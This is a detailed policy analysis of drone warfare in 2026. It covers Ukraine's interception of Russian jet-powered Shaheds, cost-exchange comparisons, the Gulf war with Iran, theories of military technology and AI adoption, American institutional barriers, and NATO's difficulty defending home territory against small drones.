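Zelensky said on 26 September that Russia had launched 2,730 jet-powered drones that month and that Ukraine had stopped only about 55 per cent of them (Fratsyvir, 2026, *Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones, loitering munitions*). In October the rate was 66 per cent, according to the Armed Forces of Ukraine (2026, *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October*). The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reports 2,688 jet-powered drones shot down that month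 (2026, *Ukrainian air defense intercepted more than 8,000 air targets in October*), which implies that Russia launched about 4,100. In late November the rate reached 77 per cent, and 255 jet-powered drones got through in a week (Vivdych, 2026, *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*). By 6 December the rate was about 80 per cent.

| Period in 2026 | Jets launched per week | Share stopped | Jets getting through per week |
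|---|---|---|---|
| 1–26 September | 735 | 55% | 330 |
| October | 920 | 66% | 310 |
| One week in late November | 1,110 | 77% | 255 |

Ukraine's interception rate rose by 22 percentage points, but the number of jets getting through each week fell by less than a quarter because Russia was launching 50% more of them. The November week may have been unusually heavy. *Ukrainian Armed Forces OWA UAV attacks in Russia* (Owl Insight, 2026) records about 2,800 jets in overnight attacks that month. If a more typical week had fewer launches, Ukraine's progress was better than the table suggests.

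Only about 70 of Russia's other drones got through in the same November week, so jets made up nearly four-fifths of the drones that reached Ukraine's cities and infrastructure. Ukraine still stops a smaller share of ordinary Shaheds than its commanders sometimes imply. Drapatyi, the commander-in-chief, said in December that his forces stop 95 to 100 per cent of them, depending on the weather, but the official figure for October was 89 per cent.

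Ukraine had more than a year's warning that jet-powered drones were coming. Harasym and colleagues blame its political and military leaders for failing to foresee how Russia would use them. Zelensky ordered faster production of high-speed interceptors and low-cost missiles on 3 September, according to the President of Ukraine's *Production of Interceptors for Jet-Powered "Shaheds" Must Be Accelerated* (2026). By then, the jets had been arriving by the thousand for two months. Prototypes were in combat trials by the end of September.

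### Old fighters and new interceptors

Ukraine could not wait for the new interceptors, so it used its fighter aircraft. Drapatyi said at a press conference reported by Fenbert that F-16s, an American design from the 1970s, make 40 per cent of the kills against jet-powered drones. Murdoch (2026) reports in *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia's Geran-4 jet drones* that French-built Mirages, mobile gun teams and interceptor drones have also helped.

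Out of every 100 jets launched in early December, then, Ukraine shot down about 80, 32 of them with F-16s. Without the F-16s or anything to replace them, 52 would have got through instead of 20. This is again an upper limit, but it suggests that a country that had scrapped its fighters to buy drones would have been in serious trouble that autumn.

Using fighters to shoot down jet drones is expensive, and missile supplies limit how often Ukraine can do it. Had F-16s again made 40 per cent of the jet-drone kills in October, they would have shot down more than 1,000 that month. Drapatyi said Ukraine was having trouble getting enough air-to-air missiles for its F-16s and Soviet-designed MiGs. RUSI's analysts describe new fighter tactics and arming other aircraft as ways to make each interception cheaper. Kyiv is also offering units fivefold reward points for downing a jet drone.

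Traditional air defence has been most useful here for gaining time. A fighter can deal with a threat its designers never expected, because it is fast, carries its own radar and has a trained pilot who can change tactics within days. A cheap interceptor built to chase slow drones has little performance to spare when the drones get faster. But without cheap interceptors, Ukraine would also need its fighters and missiles for thousands of ordinary drones a month, and it has nowhere near enough. In October its forces also shot down more than 4,400 slower attack drones and decoys.

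### What the jets cost Russia

EPIK estimates that a jet-powered drone costs around $100,000, while Frontliner puts the cost of an older Geran at $50,000 to $70,000. Meduza argues that Russia has given up the earlier drones' main advantage, their low cost. But as with FPV drones, the figure that matters is the cost per drone that gets through. The table uses $50,000 for the older drone, the low end of Frontliner's range.

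| Drone | Price | Share stopped | Cost per drone getting through |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older Geran, June | $50,000 | 90% | $500,000 |
| Jet, September | $100,000 | 55% | $222,000 |
| Jet, October | $100,000 | 66% | $294,000 |
| Jet, December | $100,000 | 80% | $500,000 |
| Older Geran, December | $50,000 | 95% | $1,000,000 |

In September a jet drone cost less than half as much per arrival as the older drone had in June. By December Ukraine had raised the jet's cost per arrival to the older drone's June level, but the jet was still cheaper than the older drone was by then. Ukraine would have to stop 90 per cent of the jets to remove that advantage, which is about the rate Zelensky has set as a goal. If the older drone costs $35,000, the figure is 86 per cent.

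The comparison counts arrivals but does not account for warheads. It also omits Russia's savings from using the jets. EPIK estimates that the jets do enough damage to replace cruise missiles against some infrastructure at about a twentieth of the price, which frees the heavier weapons for other targets.

Russia plans to spend $12 billion on jet-powered drones and loitering munitions in 2027, according to documents that Zelensky says Ukrainian intelligence obtained. At $100,000 each, that would buy up to 120,000 jet drones, more than three times the current output of about 3,000 a month. If Ukraine stopped 90 per cent of them, 12,000 would still get through over the year, or 33 a day, compared with 36 a day in the late November week. Russia may not reach such numbers, since part of the money is for other weapons and few countries can cast turbine blades for jet engines in quantity. Even so,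 Ukraine could meet its interception target without making its cities safer.

### Attacking the launchers

A defender can also try to destroy drones before they fly. Ukraine has attacked launch ramps, arms factories and oil refineries, and Welsch's database lists more than 1,500 successful strikes on Russia and Russian-held territory since 2023. These strikes have not stopped Russia from raising its output of jets.

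Ukraine's long-range drones give Russia a version of the problem Ukraine faces. Russia's defence ministry claims to have shot down 15,848 Ukrainian drones in November, according to Owl Insight, about two and a half times the number Russia launched at Ukraine in its overnight attacks. The ministry does not publish how many drones got through, so its success rate is unknown. Welsch reports that Russia is having to use modern, valuable interceptors against large numbers of drones, and that its S-300 missile stocks show signs of declining. Russia has far more territory to protect than Ukraine, and each battery it moves to a refinery leaves a gap elsewhere.

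### The Gulf in 2026

The United States and its Gulf partners had more money than Ukraine but fewer cheap interceptors to use against Iran's drones. By 2 March, shortly after the war began, the United Arab Emirates had reported 689 drones, 174 ballistic missiles and 8 cruise missiles aimed at it, according to Horowitz and Kahn. At $35,000 each, the drones cost Iran about $24 million. Shooting them all down with one Patriot missile each would have cost $2.8 billion. Defenders also had cheaper weapons, and Horowitz and Kahn estimate that an interception usually costs between five and a hundred times as much as the drone.

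Rich states can pay such bills for a while, but production limits how many interceptors they can buy. Lockheed Martin made about 600 Patriot interceptors in 2025, fewer than the drones the Emirates reported in those first days. Firing two at each of the 174 ballistic missiles would have used more than half of that year's production. American media reported possible shortages within two days of the start of the war.

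Most of the drones failed to reach their targets, but the damage was still serious. One drone attack killed six American service members. Iranian strikes also destroyed American radar systems, which makes the next attack harder to stop. Such losses are not counted in cost-exchange ratios. In Fujairah, in the Emirates, debris from an intercepted drone started a fire in an oil industry zone.

The United States focused part of its response on Iran's missile launchers, and Iran's ballistic missile fire declined. Horowitz and Kahn expected Iran to rely more on drones as it lost launchers.

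The United States also asked Ukraine for help. Zelensky replied on 5 March that his country was ready to provide interceptor drones, and said that defenders in the Middle East had used more Patriot missiles in three days than Ukraine had since 2022. He had an interest in making the comparison because he wanted more Patriots himself, but Ukraine's interception rate for ballistic missiles did then fall, from an average of 37 per cent in the first quarter of 2026 to 17 per cent in April. The Konrad Adenauer Foundation thinks the drop was probably due to shortages of Patriot missiles and other interceptors after their heavy use in the Iran war. Lockheed hopes to build 2,000 Patriot interceptors a year by 2027. Until then, every country that faces ballistic missiles will draw on the same small supply, and Washington may want to keep part of it in the Pacific to deter China.

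## How drone and AI technology spreads, and what slows its adoption

In March 2026, Gulf states were shooting down Iranian-designed drones. Russia was already mass-producing its own version, and American forces were attacking Iran with a copy. Cheap ways of stopping these drones had spread much less widely. Ukraine had them, and the Pentagon had to ask it for help after declining an earlier offer, according to Steckler. Political scientists disagree about how hard it is for a country to fight well with a weapon once it has it, and so about whether cheap drones will help weak countries catch up with strong ones.

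### Money, organisation and industry

Horowitz's theory of adoption capacity explains why some militaries take up a new weapon sooner than others. *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) argues that a state or armed group needs enough money to buy or build the technology, and an organisation that can change how it recruits, trains and operates. A rich military can afford almost any weapon but may resist one that threatens its most senior people. *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (Horowitz, 2018) gives the example of the US Air Force, which is dominated by fighter pilots and had been hesitant about uncrewed aircraft. Software that sorts drone video was easier to introduce because it threatened nobody's status. He thinks the balance of power can shift when a leading military can pay for an innovation but cannot reorganise around it.

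Technologies with commercial uses tend to spread faster than purely military ones. Companies built dense railway networks in many countries to carry freight, so no army could keep a lasting lead in moving troops by train. Stealth aircraft had no civilian market. By this reasoning, cheap drones should spread quickly, the first user's lead should be short, and the armies with the most invested in older weapons should be slow to change. Horowitz was less sure about AI. The gap between strong and weak countries could narrow if military AI closely resembles civilian AI, or widen if it depends on secret research or very expensive computing.

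Andrea and Mauro Gilli thought drones were unlikely to redistribute military power. In *Are We Really Entering the Age of Drone Warfare* (2016), an excerpt from their longer paper *The Diffusion of Drone Warfare?* (2016), they argue that drones need a costly and complex supporting system and people experienced in operating many advanced aircraft together, which many countries lack. The Diplomat's *Why Concerns Over Drone Proliferation Are Overblown* (2016) adds that rifle fire and off-the-shelf software could defeat the drones of the time.

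Individual drones are still easy to defeat, as Jajcay's losses to jamming illustrate. But an army can accept such losses when drones are cheap, and FPV drones need no airfield. The argument that drones depend on supporting systems has held up better, because an FPV strike still takes several people and Ukraine's crews rely on a shared network to find targets.

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *The Innovation Fallacy* (2024) that governments pay too much attention to who invents a technology, and that countries gain power by spreading it through their whole economy. He calls this diffusion, and the equivalent for an armed force is adoption. The United States did not make the most sophisticated machinery of the late nineteenth century, yet by 1907 its factories had more than twice as much machine power per worker as those of Britain or Germany.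 Ding credits technical schools and standard parts, which produced many competent engineers instead of a small elite.

Ding and Allan Dafoe had earlier applied this idea to war in *Engines of Power* (2021). They separate general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, from narrower ones. A general-purpose technology keeps improving, comes to be used almost everywhere and brings its full benefits only when other technologies change around it. They compare how Britain and Russia adopted electricity and submarines before and during the First World War. Russia stayed fairly close to Britain in submarines, which needed a small group of specialists. It fell far behind in electrical communications because it had too few trained people and relied on foreign suppliers that the war cut off. At Tannenberg in 1914, German commanders had access to Russian marching orders, and their army captured 100,000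 men.

Ding and Dafoe conclude from this that a general-purpose technology favours militaries that can draw on a strong civilian industry in it. They reject the idea that such technologies naturally help laggards catch up. They also do not count buying one electric generator as adopting electricity. Their evidence is thin, since it comes from one technology and mainly two countries. The submarine comparison is also imperfect, because Russian submarines depended on German engines.

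The distinction is still useful for drones. A one-way attack drone is like the submarine because a small group of engineers can master it. AI in a command network is like electricity because it needs data, training and changes in many kinds of work. The drones' electronics come from a broad, largely Chinese civilian industry. Under Ding's theory, China would therefore have a larger long-term advantage than Russia or Ukraine, which both depend on Chinese parts much as Russia once depended on German engines.

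Ding and Dafoe suggest that AI's largest military effects could take until around the 2050s if AI follows electricity's timeline. That looks late for software that can spread without new factories. Adding a language model to Maven increased its daily capacity fivefold. But Maven sped up a job that officers were already doing, and Horowitz expects militaries to accept that kind of change most easily.

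### The Shahed's route from Iran to Russia and back

The Shahed-136 spread quickly because a buyer did not have to reorganise much to use it. The basic version flies to a target its crew chose before launch, and it needs no pilot, runway or recovery. Russia could add it to its existing missile campaign. An army adopting FPV drones, by contrast, has to train thousands of pilots and find them somewhere to work near the front.

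| Date | Change | What the user had to learn |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Russia buys Shaheds from Iran, along with the technology to make them | Using cheap drones to wear down air defences ahead of missiles |
| After 2022 | Russia mass-produces its own version, the Geran, at Alabuga in Tatarstan | Staffing and supplying a large plant for one design |
| Early 2025 | Russia receives the Geran-3, which has a small Chinese jet engine | Building a faster drone, and later converting assembly lines to jet models |
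| By early 2026 | Russian operators steer some long-range drones by live video | Flying from a great distance, and finding other links after losing Starlink |
| 2026 | Iran fires thousands of one-way attack drones, possibly with Russian improvements | Protecting the drones' navigation against jamming |

Buying the design saved Russia the work of inventing it, but large-scale production still took time and central direction. By December 2025, over three years after the purchase, Russia was launching thousands of drones a month.

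Horowitz and Kahn report that some analysts believe Iran, the drone's inventor, has also benefited from Russia's experience in Ukraine and could have adopted antennas and navigation that resist jamming. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) describes a network through which China, Russia, Iran and North Korea already exchange military knowledge. The United States did not need Iran's cooperation to copy the drone, and its version went through procurement in eighteen months.

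Later versions of the drone will probably spread more slowly than the original. Jet versions cost more, and few countries can make the engines in quantity. Each improvement that helps the drone get past a good defence therefore reduces the number of countries able to build it, although poorer buyers can still use the old version against enemies with weak defences.

A defence against the Shahed is harder to copy than the drone itself. A country needs sensors across its territory, a network to share what they detect, and trained crews close enough to respond. The United States could ask for Ukrainian help within days, but building such a system around its bases and in the Gulf states would take much longer.

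### What armed drones have done for their owners

An essay published by the Hoover Institution reports that more than 90 countries operate drones, and that over half of them are developing or buying armed ones. Many first bought drones for surveillance, border patrol or disaster response. The count includes countries with a few surveillance aircraft as well as those with an industry like Ukraine's, so it shows how widely drones have spread but not how well each country can fight with them.

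In the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh, Azerbaijani drones destroyed around 60 Armenian air-defence systems in the opening phase, and Azerbaijan won in 44 days. The war persuaded many observers that drones could be decisive, but *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (Calcara, Gilli and colleagues, 2022) gives more credit to the preparation behind the drone strikes. Azerbaijan first sent in old Soviet An-2 aircraft converted to fly by remote control. Armenian radars revealed their positions by tracking these decoys, and Azerbaijani weapons then attacked them. Turkish electronic warfare equipment blinded other radars.

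Armenia's defences were also weak. Most of its missile batteries were Soviet designs from the 1960s and 1970s, and its sensors shared little data, so short-range units sometimes detected a drone they could not reach. Later in the war Armenia fielded better jammers and missiles with Russian help, and the drones lost part of their advantage, but these defences were too few and came too late to change the result.

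The drones gave the richer side an advantage. In 2000 Azerbaijan spent $141 million on defence and Armenia spent $152 million. By 2020 Azerbaijan was spending $2.2 billion and Armenia $638 million. Calcara and colleagues found that drone use also depended on skill in Syria's Idlib region, where Turkish forces used about twenty large drones in early 2020 and located Syrian soldiers by hacking their phones. Turkey abruptly lost its advantage once Syrian troops gave up their phones and communicated on paper.

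The study is strong evidence that buying drones is not enough. It provides less evidence about whether drones help the weaker side, because it covers only drones weighing more than 600 kilograms. Ukraine has used much smaller ones to hold off a bigger army, though with substantial help from allies. Stratfor, a geopolitical analysis firm, argued in 2025 that cheap technology had narrowed the power gap between Ukraine and Russia, perhaps only temporarily, because a large power can copy the weapons and develop countermeasures.

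Armed groups have gained most from drones when they wanted to disrupt or frighten an opponent. The Houthis could make the US Navy use up expensive missiles even though they lacked the trained infantry and supply lines an army needs to take ground. Righetti and Boulanin (2026) report in *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* that Islamic State has used commercial drones and free flight-planning software for almost a decade.

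Mexican drug cartels have adopted drones especially fast. Kempkey and colleagues cite 5 cartel drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first six months of 2023. These figures do not measure how much territory or money the cartels gained. In 2025 Ukrainian counterintelligence was investigating reports that people linked to cartels had joined Ukraine's International Legion to learn to fly FPV drones. Attacks had risen steeply well before those reports, so the cartels evidently did not need the Legion's training to start using drones, though it could make them more dangerous.

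A foreign backer can supply some of the skill and equipment that a smaller force lacks, as Turkey did for Azerbaijan. Kempkey and colleagues count six outside states involved in Sudan's war, and each is a possible source of drones, parts or trainers. Measuring a group's capacity by its own budget or workshops could therefore be badly misleading. A group that depends on a backer may also lose its technicians and spare parts if the backer changes its policy.

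### What spreads quickly and what does not

Parts and software spread fastest because civilians also want them. Righetti and Boulanin write that Betaflight, a free program for controlling multi-rotor drones, has become common among Ukrainian makers of attack drones. They also point to 3D printing and open hardware designs. They think any motivated person or group could build a simple mobile weapon from open designs and commercial components, whereas only a few well-resourced states can produce nuclear weapons.

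Videos of successful strikes help spread tactics. An enemy who sees a drone follow a trench or hit a moving truck may start working on the same method. But the videos seldom show the failed flights, the choice of radio frequencies or the repairs. Kempkey and colleagues argue that war zones provide knowledge that open sources cannot, such as how to make equipment work while an enemy is trying to stop it. People carry much of this knowledge with them, so foreign volunteers and instructors are important in spreading it.

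Money limits the number of countries that can fight as Ukraine does. In March 2025 Ukraine announced plans to buy 4.5 million FPV drones that year and allocated over $2.6 billion, about $580 per drone. A cartel can afford hundreds, but few small states could spend as much as Ukraine every year. A buyer may therefore meet Horowitz's test of financial capacity for owning some drones but not for replacing them by the million.

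Ukraine's organisation took years to develop as well. Stratfor traces it partly to volunteers who began building drones in 2014, eight years before the full invasion. Around 1,700 new local aid groups then formed in the war's early weeks, and many helped to supply the army. By 2025 more than 1,500 companies had joined the Brave1 platform, which connects inventors with combat units. Another country could copy the platform in months, but it would find it harder to develop the volunteers and companies that use it.

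In Operation Spiderweb, its attack on Russian air bases on 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service reportedly used 117 small drones worth $70,000 to $117,000 altogether. American officials estimated that the drones destroyed about ten aircraft and hit another ten. The price excludes the secret preparations and the operators needed to attack five bases across five time zones. Very few of the many groups that could buy 117 drones could organise such an operation.

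Training, data and repair capacity are slow to build. American soldiers who fly the Army's larger drones need at least a year of schooling before their first real mission. In 2024 the manager of an Army AI project described the service's data as scattered, unlabelled and in "pretty tough shape". Buying another army's software would solve only part of this problem, because recognition models often perform worse on footage unlike their training examples. Steckler heard that Ukraine has too few catapults for launching larger drones and that they break after about twenty launches.

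The Gillis were right that drone warfare needs people and systems that spread slowly, but they underestimated how much a force could achieve before it had all of them. Drones were cheap enough that Ukraine could fight while it was still learning, and could afford failed designs. Horowitz's prediction about commercial technology fits the rapid spread of drones, while Ding's emphasis on broad skills better explains why the forces that use them get such different results.

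### Eight barriers in the American military

The United States has money and advanced technology, so it is a good test of how much organisation matters. Steckler builds on Horowitz and Ding to sort the obstacles to AI in the American military into eight groups, with autonomous drones as his main case. He also asks which of these obstacles would disappear in a total war with an equal opponent.

| Barrier | Example | In a major war |
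|---|---|---|
| Technical problems | Waymo's driverless cars still need remote human help in difficult situations | Money and talent help, but the hardest problems may remain |
| Cultural inertia | Army aviators treated drones as assistants to helicopters | Old habits survive at first, then give way |
| Bureaucratic processes | A programme meant to deliver thousands of cheap drones by August 2025 delivered hundreds | Decisions speed up quickly |
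| Political obstacles | Congress has repeatedly stopped the Air Force from retiring its Global Hawk surveillance drone | Opposition is among the first barriers to fall |
| Industrial challenges | Makers of uncrewed boats compete with AI data centres for the same engines | Output rises, but some parts stay unavailable |
| Testing and evaluation | The Navy's MQ-8C drone helicopter flew a year after its contract and waited until 2019 for clearance to operate | Testing speeds up, but units still need basic reliability |
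| Integration into units | A warship captain delayed an AI software update during the 2024 fighting with the Houthis | The work remains complex, however urgent the war |
| Human oversight | Pilots in Afghanistan sometimes waited an hour for permission to fire | Some delay remains while people approve strikes |

The groups overlap, and a single programme can fail for several of these reasons. The best example is the Army's attempt to pair drones with Apache attack helicopters, and Steckler served in one of the squadrons involved. The attempt began successfully in Iraq in 2006, when a unit called Task Force ODIN teamed drones with Apaches and kept adjusting its equipment and methods. The colonel who commanded the aviation brigade told Steckler that missions succeeded 80 per cent of the time when the aircraft worked alone and up to 95 per cent when they worked together.

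From 2014 the US Army paired Apaches with the RQ-7 Shadow, a surveillance drone that had mostly served infantry brigades. It chose the Shadow as a temporary replacement for a retiring scout helicopter because the drone was familiar and compatible with the Apache. The pairing worked poorly. The Shadow took a long time to launch and could not fly in some of the wind and rain that Apaches could handle. Technical faults in the link between the two aircraft also added to the work of already busy helicopter crews.

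Some units left their Shadows at home when they deployed. The Army spent hundreds of millions of dollars on the programme and kept it until 2025. It was still publishing papers in favour of the programme in 2024, months after announcing its end. Steckler's squadron won an award as the Army's top aviation battalion in 2021, partly for its commitment to the pairing. Steckler blames a culture that rewarded persistence and gave junior officers no good way to report failure.

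The Shadow's history supports Horowitz's emphasis on organisation, because the same drone had different value in different units. A former operator told Steckler that the infantry considered it an asset and the aviators "just a liability". But not every drone is rejected because officers are conservative. The crews who left the Shadow behind were right to do so, since they had better surveillance aircraft available. Leaders had insisted on the wrong machine for a decade, so faster adoption would have meant abandoning it sooner.

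Concerns about status have also delayed the adoption of useful technology. Ding and Dafoe describe how the US Navy could have used radio from 1899 but took about fifteen years to integrate it fully, because senior officers saw it as a threat to their authority at sea. The defence analyst Kryzhanivska told Steckler that senior Ukrainian leaders at first resisted FPV drones, and later fibre-guided ones, because they seemed low-tech. Pressure from the front changed their minds, after Russia had gained an early advantage.

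Military exercises can reveal such problems before a war does. In an exercise in Germany, Ukrainian drone operators reportedly nearly wiped out an American armoured brigade, which suggests that the brigade had not learned to hide, disperse and defend itself against drones. The result is evidence of habits, because a unit that gathers its vehicles in the open during an exercise would do the same in a real war, but it cannot predict losses in battle. NATO demonstrated an AI-powered interceptor system with live fire in Poland in November 2025. Such a demonstration can show that a device works, but only an exercise against a capable opponent shows whether ordinary units can use it under pressure.

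Some American units have started to learn this way. A thirteen-person team in the Army's 25th Infantry Division builds and tests its own drones. Steckler recommends many more ranges where units can fly and crash drones, and anonymous channels for reporting equipment failures. These measures would cost little compared with new aircraft, but commanders would have to accept visible failures that could harm their careers under the present promotion system.

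Steckler would keep some barriers to adoption. Ukraine has cut its approval time for drones from one or two years to as little as two weeks, and one soldier told him, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." That works for a cheap drone with a human pilot, but a faulty autonomous weapon could kill friendly troops or civilians before anyone stopped using it. The Pentagon nonetheless cut its testing office's staff by nearly 74 per cent in 2025. Steckler argues that this cut could slow adoption, because soldiers will not rely on systems they distrust.

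War would speed up decisions but would not immediately produce experienced units. The United States agreed in May 2023 to send F-16s to Ukraine, and leading Ukrainian pilots began training soon after. The first aircraft arrived in August 2024, but Ukraine needed several more months before it could fly them consistently, and some crashes were linked to pilot error. The process took well over a year even though Ukraine had an urgent need, skilled pilots and a proven aircraft.

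## Cheap drones and the defence of home territory

Ukraine built its network of sensors and interceptor crews under daily attack. Most NATO countries have nothing comparable, because they expected threats to their territory to come from aircraft, missiles and armies. Since 2025 small drones have appeared over NATO towns, airports and military bases, usually one or a few at a time, and governments have often been unable to say who sent them.

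### Why air defences miss small drones

Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides anything both low and distant. A radar on a 20-metre mast can in principle detect an airliner at 10,000 metres from about 430 kilometres away, but it can detect an object at 100 metres from only about 60 kilometres away. Hills and trees shorten the range for low objects further. A small drone also returns a faint echo, much like a bird's. Operators watching for jets normally filter out slow objects, because birds and cars would otherwise fill the screen, and this can remove slow drones too. Cameras, microphones and radio receivers help, but each works over a short distance.

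If a sensor detects small drones up to 10 kilometres away, each site covers 20 kilometres of border, and a 1,000-kilometre border needs 50 sites. With a range of 5 kilometres, it needs 100. Both figures are minimums, because a drone that crosses where two neighbouring circles of coverage touch is in range for almost none of its flight. To keep every drone in view for at least 16 kilometres, sites with a 10-kilometre range must be 12 kilometres apart, which requires about 83 sites.

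| Drone's speed | Time to fly 16 km | Time to fly 100 km | Distance flown in 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 185 km/h | 5 minutes | 32 minutes | 46 km |
| 600 km/h | 1.6 minutes | 10 minutes | 150 km |

The last column matters because fighters on air-policing duty can need about 15 minutes to take off. By then a jet-powered drone could be over a city well inside the country, so defenders need interceptors near its path as well as a warning from the border.

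False alarms are another cost. If each of 50 sites mistook a bird or a light aircraft for a drone once a week, the country would have about 2,600 false alarms a year. With 20 actual drone crossings a year, fewer than one alarm in a hundred would be real. European Security & Defence (2026), a trade magazine, puts the cost of flying an F-35 at $33,000 to $42,000 an hour. Sending up two F-35s for an hour after every alarm would cost more than $170 million a year.

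### The drones over Poland

On the night of 9 September 2025, Russian drones flew into Poland. Zagorodnyuk counts 19, while European Security & Defence estimates 23. Dutch F-35s and Polish F-16s shot down four of them, supported by an Italian radar aircraft and a NATO tanker. It was the first time NATO aircraft had fired on a Russian military threat. Nobody was hurt, but some buildings were lightly damaged in southern and eastern Poland, where most of the drones came down. Polish media later reported that a missile from an F-16, not a drone, had hit one of the houses.

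The magazine reports that a Polish F-16 fired a type of missile that costs about $1 million. If each of the four kills took one such missile, and four fighters each flew for seven hours at the F-35's hourly cost, the response cost about $5 million, excluding the tanker, the radar aircraft and the ground batteries. Russia would have spent $1.15 million on 23 armed Gerans at $50,000 each, or less than $60,000 on 23 decoys at $2,500 each. Polish accounts described most of the recovered drones as unarmed decoys, so the lower figure is probably closer to what Russia spent.

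NATO can easily afford $5 million for one night, but Zagorodnyuk is concerned about what its members would do if the drones outnumbered their aircraft by ten to one or more. About four in five of the drones also escaped the jets. The Polish response showed resolve and protected Polish citizens, but Poland could not repeat it every night.

Russia admitted launching the drones but said it had not aimed them at Poland. Independent faults would rarely send nineteen drones over the same border in one night, so the incursions probably had a common cause. Russia may have routed the drones there deliberately, or jamming may have pushed them off course together. The right response depends on the cause, because a government can threaten retaliation for a test of its defences but gains little by threatening it for an accident.

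Poland called for consultations under Article 4 of the North Atlantic Treaty, which members can use when they believe their security is threatened. On 12 September NATO launched Operation Eastern Sentry, with extra aircraft, ground-based air defences and warships from six countries. Poland and Denmark also brought in Ukrainian experts to train their troops (Gosselin-Malo 2025, *Combat mass and speed*).

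### Drones that never crossed the border

Operation Spiderweb, Ukraine's attack on Russian air bases in June 2025, bypassed Russia's border defences. Ukraine's security service smuggled 117 drones into the country, hid them in lorries and launched them near the bases. It said the drones had hit 41 aircraft, while the American estimate was 20. Russia's defence ministry acknowledged fires among aircraft at two bases and said it had repelled attacks at three others.

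The American estimate is the best of the three, because Ukraine had reason to exaggerate and Russia had reason to hide its losses. By that estimate, about one drone in six hit an aircraft, compared with one in three on Ukraine's figures. At their reported price, the drones cost less than $6,000 for each aircraft hit. Some of the aircraft were long-range bombers that Russia no longer builds. By Ukraine's account, the operation took about eighteen months to prepare, so an attacker could not easily repeat it often.

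Sensors on the frontier would not have detected these drones, because they took off deep inside Russia. Customs officers and the security services had the best chance of stopping the operation. After that, only the guards at the bases could have stopped it, and they had very little time. The attack did more damage because aircraft were parked in the open.

Other countries also face drones from inside their own borders. In Newsroom America's *DHS and Four Federal Departments Expand Interagency Effort to Counter Drone Threats* (2026), Todd Blanche, the US attorney general, cited the arrest that summer of five men accused of planning to use drones armed with explosives in and around a White House event. The FBI's director said agents had seized more than 700 drones during the football World Cup. There is no sign that most were weapons. A spectator taking an aerial photograph may use the same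 model as an attacker, and police near a stadium have to react before they know which they are facing.

### Nuisance, accident or test?

Many drone incidents have taken place far from Russia. European Security & Defence lists drone flights in late 2025 near Copenhagen airport, near an airport and an air base in the southern Netherlands, and over a French naval base in Brittany, where the French authorities reported neutralising five drones. Copenhagen airport stopped air traffic for almost four hours. According to the magazine, the reasons for the drone flights are mysterious, but there is a credible risk that Russian agents or local sympathisers are behind them, and such flights can disrupt an economy and gather intelligence.

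The United States has a similar problem with unexplained sightings. In *AFWERX moves to operationalize counter-drone analytics prototype as unauthorized incursions surge* (Vincent, 2026), Cory Siskind, the chief executive of a company that sells drone-tracking software to the Air Force, says the head of US Northern Command, which is responsible for defending the homeland, has reported one to two drone intrusions a day at military installations. According to Siskind, the commander could not say whether the problem was growing or more sensors were detecting it. While the military is still installing detectors, a rise in recorded intrusions is not by itself evidence of a growing threat.

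Records of drone sightings are also poor. Siskind described soldiers logging sightings in a spreadsheet and turning them into a slide for their commander every day. Some sent the data away for analysis and two months later received a presentation that was already out of date. Siskind's company has a commercial interest in calling the old method inadequate, but keeping separate records at each base would make it hard to notice when one operator visits several bases.

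Reports from the public are even less reliable. In late 2024 the FBI received more than 5,000 drone reports, many from around New Jersey, and only about 100 led to further investigation. Federal agencies concluded that the sightings included lawful drones, crewed aircraft and stars. A small share of sightings can still be serious. Vincent (2026) notes in *One year in, America's counter-drone task force* that some incursions over American bases reportedly involved coordinated groups with long flight times, and that officials have not publicly explained several of them.

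Close to the war, the drones are often military. *French jet on NATO mission shoots down drone in Latvian airspace* (Sytas and Laizans, 2026) describes military drones straying over Russia's neighbours. Jets shot down a drone over Latvia in June 2026, another in Romania in July (The Jerusalem Post, *Romania shoots down drone in airspace incursion for first time*), and a third over Lithuania in September, where the jets were Italian (ABC News, *NATO jets down drone in Lithuanian airspace*, 2026). A stray drone may be Ukrainian, since Ukraine sends thousands of long-range drones into Russia and jamming can push those off course as well.

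Fighter jets cannot reliably shoot down even one drone. NATO jets failed twice to shoot one down over Lithuania in November 2026, according to Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026). Controllers that night were dealing with four drones and dozens of suspected weather balloons approaching from Belarus. Smugglers have used balloons to carry cigarettes into Lithuania, so criminals seeking profit can occupy air defences as effectively as a hostile state.

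No government has published a tally of incidents by cause. The evidence suggests that most intrusions over American bases and Western European airports are nuisance or error, and that most single drones near Ukraine are strays. Deliberate tests are probably a minority, and the Polish incursion is the strongest candidate for one. But a country that dismisses every drone as a nuisance would also dismiss a reconnaissance flight, so governments need to identify operators more than they need to shoot down every drone.

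### Who may shoot

In wartime, a soldier can usually fire at an enemy drone. In peacetime, American federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, so shooting one down may be a crime unless Congress has exempted the shooter's agency. Another law keeps the armed forces out of most police work. A base commander may therefore have the equipment to stop a drone but no authority to use it beyond the fence, where the local police may have the authority but lack the equipment. In a speech quoted by Vincent, FBI official Bryan Stevens placed drone defence at "the seam between military capability and civilian authority".

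Governments also have good reasons to hold fire. Debris from the 710 drones that Ukraine stopped on 13 May 2026 fell in 26 places. A country under attack accepts this because the drones would have done more damage, but that does not justify bringing down a hobbyist's camera drone over a town. Jamming can interfere with airliners' navigation, and lasers can endanger pilots. An airport may be safer if it stops flights for an hour and looks for the operator.

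The Pentagon set up Joint Interagency Task Force 401 in August 2025 to bring the agencies together. A year later its commander, Brigadier General Matt Ross, said it still had "a ton of work to do", and officials were working towards a national network for detecting drones. In October 2026 a Pentagon memorandum ordered faster approval of counter-drone systems and required officials to document each refusal and send it to the task force, according to Newsroom America. The next month five departments signed an agreement on testing and deploying the equipment, under which the Federal Aviation Administration will quickly assess each system's safety. The agreement builds on a temporary flight restriction along the Mexican border and a completed safety assessment of the Pentagon's laser weapon.

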